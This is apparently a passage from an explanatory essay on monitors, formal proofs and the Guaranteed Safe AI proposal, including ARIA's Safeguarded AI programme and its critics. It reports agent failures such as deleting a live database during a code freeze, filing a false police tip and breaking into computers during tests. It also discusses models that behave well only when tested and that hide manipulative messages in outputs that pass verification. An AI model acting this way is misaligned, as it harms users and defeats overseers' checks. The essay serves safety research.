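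Amazon sells a service that relies on this kind of translation. Its Automated Reasoning checks use a language model to turn a company's policy into rules for a solver (*VERAFI*, 2025), then compare a chatbot's answers with those rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). This is the vendor's own best-case figure, and it doesn't show how many wrong answers the service approves.

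AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the policy is defined. According to AWS's documentation, the service returns its findings without blocking anything, and the customer has to decide what to do with a faulty answer.

### Which failures a rule would have stopped

If a monitor works correctly, the listed rules hold for every action it observes. It does nothing about harms that no rule covers, so the choice of rules matters. On R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records, the five general rules from Kekatos and colleagues' offline study flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues' rules caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe. But the team based these rules on the benchmark's own list of risks, and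 a company rarely has such a list for its agent.

Most of the agent failures described earlier have a rule that would have stopped them:

| Failure | Possible rule | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | no changes to live data during a freeze | a record of the freeze that the monitor can read |
| excessive refunds | never refund more than the customer paid | accurate payment records |
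| false police tip | no form submissions without approval | a person who reads the form |
| shortened links | check the address a link finally leads to | following the link safely |
| break-ins during security tests | connect only to listed computers | a correct list |
| Keeper's lost preferences | no deletion of preferences without approval | a reviewer who notices what the code does |

A list of permitted computers would have prevented the break-ins whatever the models believed about the systems, but the people who mistakenly connected the test to the internet could also have made a mistake in the list. The rules about forms and preferences work by restoring human approval, so they make the agent less autonomous.

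All these rules are also easier to write after an incident. Beforehand, someone at Anthropic would have had to foresee that a model making up example tasks might contact the police. A rule to prevent the attack on the university server would have been even harder to write, because the model attacked it through a public tool that its task required it to use. A rule could have allowed only the kinds of request the tool was meant for, but someone would have had to define those for every website the agent might visit.

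Rules about actions also miss failures that consist only of text. When Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo's attacks, 82% of those that got past their monitor involved no harmful action. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others changed what it told the user. Such rules also wouldn't catch an agent that draws a wrong conclusion and reports it, as the models did in the logic experiments.

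## The proposal to guarantee whole systems, and the objections to it

A runtime monitor can ensure that an agent gets approval before it pays for goods, but not that the goods arrive. Their arrival depends on the world outside the agent, so a proof of it would have to describe that world too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed requiring such proofs for AI systems that could do serious harm. Its 17 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper describes a family of methods with three parts in common, not a finished system.

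### World model, specification and verifier

The world model describes what could happen after each possible output of the AI system. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. For world models, the lowest level is having no model, and the next is a simulator trained on data, which nobody can inspect. Models that AI helps write and human experts check rank higher, and models proven to agree with the laws of physics rank above those. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. The highest-level specification would cover everything people might want in every situation,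 and nobody knows how to write one.

### A transformer and 200 electric cars

Supporters often use power grids as an example. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Britain. Learning-based methods could do this, but grid operators haven't adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. A much smaller version of the problem, with invented numbers, shows what a guarantee would involve.

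Suppose 200 homes share a transformer that can safely carry 600 kilowatts. Each home has an electric car that draws 7 kilowatts while charging, so charging them all at once would take 1,400 kilowatts. An AI controller decides every 15 minutes which cars to charge.

The world model includes a forecast of the electricity the homes use for purposes other than car charging, such as heating and cooking. It assumes that in any quarter-hour, the probability of actual use exceeding the forecast by more than 60 kilowatts is at most one in a million, whatever happened before. It allows for every possible pattern of when people plug in their cars, rather than predicting one, and the proof has to work for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because it is so hard to predict.

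The specification can follow an example from Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme:

*P(harm occurs with the AI, but would not have occurred if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.*

Here, harm means overloading the transformer at any time during a day. A controller that did nothing, meaning it charged no cars, would meet a requirement to avoid harm. The engineers therefore need a second requirement, for example that every car gets two hours of charging overnight whenever the forecast leaves room.

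To establish the safety limit, the verifier has to prove that for every forecast and every pattern of plugged-in cars,

*power used for charging ≤ 540 − forecast,*

with no charging at all if the right side is negative. The AI can then cause an overload only if actual use exceeds the forecast by more than 60 kilowatts. The chance of that is at most one in a million per quarter-hour. A day has 96 quarter-hours, so the chance for the whole day is at most 96 in a million, just under one in 10,000. This last step is valid even if the forecast errors are related to each other.

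Engineers could try to prove the inequality for the controller's neural network, as Katz and colleagues did for simple properties of ACAS Xu. Passing the network's output through a short verified program that cuts any excessive request would be easier. The safety limit would then hold however badly the network performed, and the network would affect only how well the cars charge.

### What the bound depends on

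The proof assumes that the chargers obey commands, the meters are accurate, and nobody connects a large new load that the forecast leaves out. Engineers would also need evidence for the one-in-a-million figure. By the 3/n rule, that means three million quarter-hours without a larger error, or about 86 years of records from one transformer. A thousand similar transformers would supply that much data in a month, but the records wouldn't be independent, because one unexpectedly cold evening could affect all the transformers at once.

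The proof therefore reduces what engineers have to measure. They still have to measure forecast errors, but these stay much the same when the AI controller changes. Without the proof, they would have to count overloads under the controller and start again whenever the developer updated it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps will really be safe with probability at least

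*(1 − ε)ⁿ.*

Suppose the chance that one of the assumptions fails is one in 100,000 per quarter-hour, perhaps because a faulty update makes the chargers ignore commands. Over the 96 quarter-hours in a day, the formula gives 99.9%, so the real limit on the daily risk is about one in a thousand, ten times the proved limit. Over a year, the chance that an assumption fails at least once is about 30%.

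For this reason, the proposal includes a runtime monitor that compares the world model with what actually happens, and a simple backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. Here, the backup would stop all charging. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup can still bring the system to safety after the AI's next step, which is much easier than proving safety for a whole year. But chargers that ignore the AI's commands would probably ignore the backup's too, so the backup needs its own switch.

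### The argument that proof is necessary

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Tests sample a limited number of situations, whereas a proof covers every case in the model. An attacker may also search harder for failures than the testers did. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. An AI system that recognises a test could also behave well only during the test.

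The proposal's supporters also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade. They attribute this improvement to better theory. The comparison supports using mathematical models in engineering, but it supports formal proof less strongly, because bridge engineers achieved the improvement without machine-checked guarantees. They mostly calculate estimates and add generous safety margins.

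People can check a proof without trusting its author, as with Lean's kernel, so an AI system that nobody understands could do the difficult work of finding the proof. Regulators and the public could examine the specification and argue about its assumptions. Developers could also reuse a specification and world model for each new AI system, whereas they have to repeat many tests each time.

Researchers could instead try to understand the AI system itself well enough to prove it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues think modelling the system's environment may often be easier, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. This is clearly true for the transformer, but less clear for a system that deals with people, because its environment includes human minds.

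### Using powerful AI to write tools

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper, had presented their own version the year before. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using the most powerful neural networks to discover algorithms and write them out as ordinary programs with proofs. People would deploy only the programs, not the networks. He gives the example of Bengio inventing a better way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than send him up to steer the rocket.

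This works when someone can specify the task and an ordinary program can do it well. Trials of verified code generation show that AI systems can already write many such programs. Tegmark also conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into programs. He gives no evidence beyond an analogy: cats can't code, while people can write down a modest part of what they know.

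His example of a real application is Signal, and Google DeepMind has since verified part of it. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, when the team tried older versions with known flaws, the proofs failed, as they should have.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library for Python, makes two objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He expects explicit programs to remain worse than neural networks at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies that use only programs would fall behind. He also thinks a ban on agents would be unstable, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

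Omohundro replied that people can get the solutions they want from an AI system that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs. He agrees that others may build agents anyway, and wants verified infrastructure that those agents can't break into. His reply partly answers the second objection, because verified infrastructure is useful however many agents there are. It doesn't answer the first, since many valuable tasks, such as giving legal advice, have no formal statement.

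### What ARIA planned and what it changed

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to test this approach. Under Dalrymple's 2024 plan, researchers would first build a common language and software for world models, specifications and proofs. They would then train an AI controller that had a proved safety bound and still outperformed uncertified controllers in simulation. Finally, they would persuade an organisation to use such a system in practice.

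Dalrymple hoped that this would lead companies and governments to agree to use the most powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs. In his simplified model, they would agree only if the restricted systems provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and the world needed less than 15 years to make unrestricted AI safe to release.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, so paying a team to develop them had become much less useful. He had already expected to reject all the applicants.

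Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to the common tools and gives another reason for the change, that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified software withstood prolonged attacks by security experts, including attacks on a helicopter with a crew.

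ARIA also dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems such as power grids. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI while the most dangerous models might still be unavailable to the public, but rapid progress disproved that assumption. The page lists eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. According to the funding page of the same name, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team probes each verified system for weaknesses by attacking it.

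ARIA let the physical projects funded in the first round finish, but the results it describes are preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The programme page lists no deployed controller with a proved safety bound.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before the main team could try to build such a controller, so the cancellation isn't strong evidence that one is impossible. It does count against the original strategy, which depended on powerful AI staying restricted long enough for the world to agree on gatekeepers. The programme will now probably end in 2027 without testing its boldest claim, that a controller for a complex physical system can be both provably safe and better than its competitors.

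### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

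Dickson thinks most serious threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. Modellers would also need to know the body's exact starting state, yet scientists at Google spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain.

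Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) is the most detailed reply. She agrees that every guarantee concerns a model, but argues that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, not a precise description. This means it may allow things that can't happen but must never exclude something that can. For example, the transformer model doesn't have to include what anyone is cooking if its 60-kilowatt margin is right. Exact starting conditions matter much less for the same reason.

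This answers Dickson's point about precision, but a model that allows too much is useless. If a chatbot's world model allowed a reader to do anything after reading a message, every message could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject them all. To approve any message, the modellers would have to exclude some human reactions, and nobody knows which are safe to exclude.

Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The developers modeled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot learned to play well enough to win matches against people. This shows that a simple model can be good enough for a task, but Ammann notes that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. Being accurate enough to win points is a lower standard than a safety guarantee.

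In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and turned down an offer to be a co-author. He also wrote that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if its supporters really believed they had a guarantee. This second objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still matches the world.

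Robin Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. For example, Young says that the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own outputs is NP-complete even in simplified versions. So, as with neural networks, some cases may take impractically long to verify. This result doesn't rule out systems designed to be easy to verify, such as the charging controller with its short safety program.

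### The dangerous DNA sequence

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should come with proofs that they can't produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds replied that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson similarly argued that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a whole human body for years.

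Supporters gave two different answers. Omohundro proposed that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences, and that the machine have to prove only that it makes nothing else. He wrote that he had never meant for a computer to decide what is safe. His requirement is easy to specify because a program can compare two sequences letter by letter. But someone still has to decide what goes on the list, and researchers, whose work often depends on making new sequences, would have to wait for approval of each one.

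Ammann's answer is a test that a computer could run on new sequences. She argues that to show a virus can't infect people, it's enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pairing lets the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution. She acknowledges that the full system is beyond current technology. The test also covers only infection, and Dickson had pointed out that DNA can do harm in other ways, for example if someone inserts it directly into human cells.

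One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a claim that nobody had made, because Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that can't make *certain* pathogens. That is a fair description of one passage in their paper, but Dickson's objection applies to another, where they propose an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

Even a perfect proof about a DNA machine might not describe the machine in the laboratory. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine's circuits match the proof or contain a hidden back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates and hardware that reveals tampering. These would make fraud harder, but the buyer would have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Dickson is therefore right that inspections would still be necessary.

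### Does it replace other safety work?

Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on making AI systems themselves safe. He also considers the weights of large models far too complex to verify. Ammann largely agrees on both points. She proposes treating a powerful model as an untrusted source of solutions and verifying only what it produces. She doesn't claim this would make a chatbot safe.

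A clever AI system might still hide something harmful in a solution that passes every check, such as a message that manipulates its reader. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, so it could communicate at most one bit of information. This would work for a question such as "What is the smallest number with this property?" But a business plan or almost any useful program can be written in countless ways. For such tasks, Ammann suggests limiting the AI's freedom to choose among correct solutions, which would make hidden messages shorter without ruling them out.

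Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work could be done under these restrictions. Nobody in the discussion offered an estimate. The answer matters a great deal to the strategy because, if the share is small, companies will have a strong incentive to use unrestricted AI for the rest.

### Too late or too restrictive?

Dickson expected AI to become good at proving theorems but thought the harder problems were modelling the world and writing specifications. He predicted that AI would help much with those only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. The Riemann proof shows that he was right about theorem proving, but it is still unclear whether he was right about the rest. Ammann acknowledges in the revised plan that as proofs become easier to produce, the specifications and assumptions become the parts people most need to check, and the plan funds tools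 to help them do so.

Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood systems when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are important. Ammann's best answer is that closed systems matter because dangerous AI could attack them. A verified power grid or water supply would be harder to attack, whoever built the AI and whatever its goals. ARIA has in effect adopted the more modest aim of verifying such systems.

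That aim doesn't require anyone to restrict powerful AI, so it avoids the problem of competition. But it protects people only from harms that go through verified systems. A secure power grid wouldn't stop a chatbot from encouraging someone's delusions, or an office agent from deleting a customer's preferences.

### Which claims survive, and what would settle the rest

Whether a guarantee is realistic depends mostly on whether people can write the specification and set limits on what the world will do:

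| System | Requirement to specify | What the world model must limit | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging at one transformer | load below 600 kilowatts | forecast errors | good |
| Warehouse robot | no contact with people at speed | how fast a person can move | good, if the robot may stop often |
| DNA machine with an approved list | sequence is on the list | ways to tamper with the machine | good for software, harder for hardware |
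| DNA machine for any sequence | harmless to people | human biology | no known method |
| Chatbot or agent on the open web | truthful, harmless | how people and websites will react | no known method |

The warehouse robot also shows that cautious assumptions can make a system less useful. If the model allows for a person running towards the robot at any moment, the robot has to slow down whenever someone is near, and in a busy warehouse it might hardly move. Engineers can instead assume that people walk, which makes the robot more useful, but then the guarantee no longer covers someone who runs.

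The kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for could settle much of the dispute about bounded systems. An operator could publish its assumptions and its limit of one overload per transformer in 10,000 days, then run the charging controller on 1,000 transformers for a year. If the assumptions were right, the AI would cause an average of at most about 37 overloads. Several hundred would show that the model was wrong. The operator would also have to report how often the backup took over and how much charging the cars received compared with an ordinary controller, because a safe system that left cars uncharged would prove the critics right about usefulness.

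ARIA's cybersecurity projects could provide similar evidence about software within a year or two. The case for the proposal would be weaker if the attacking team often breaks in by exploiting false assumptions about hardware or users, as happened with earlier verified systems. It would be stronger if the verified components resist attack and cost little more than ordinary ones.

Dickson's claim about modelling needs a different test. AI systems could write world models of several real power networks or warehouses, and experts could check them. Researchers could then compare the models with a year of new data and count how often something happened that a model had ruled out. They would also check whether the models ruled out enough to be useful, because a model that allowed everything would never be wrong.
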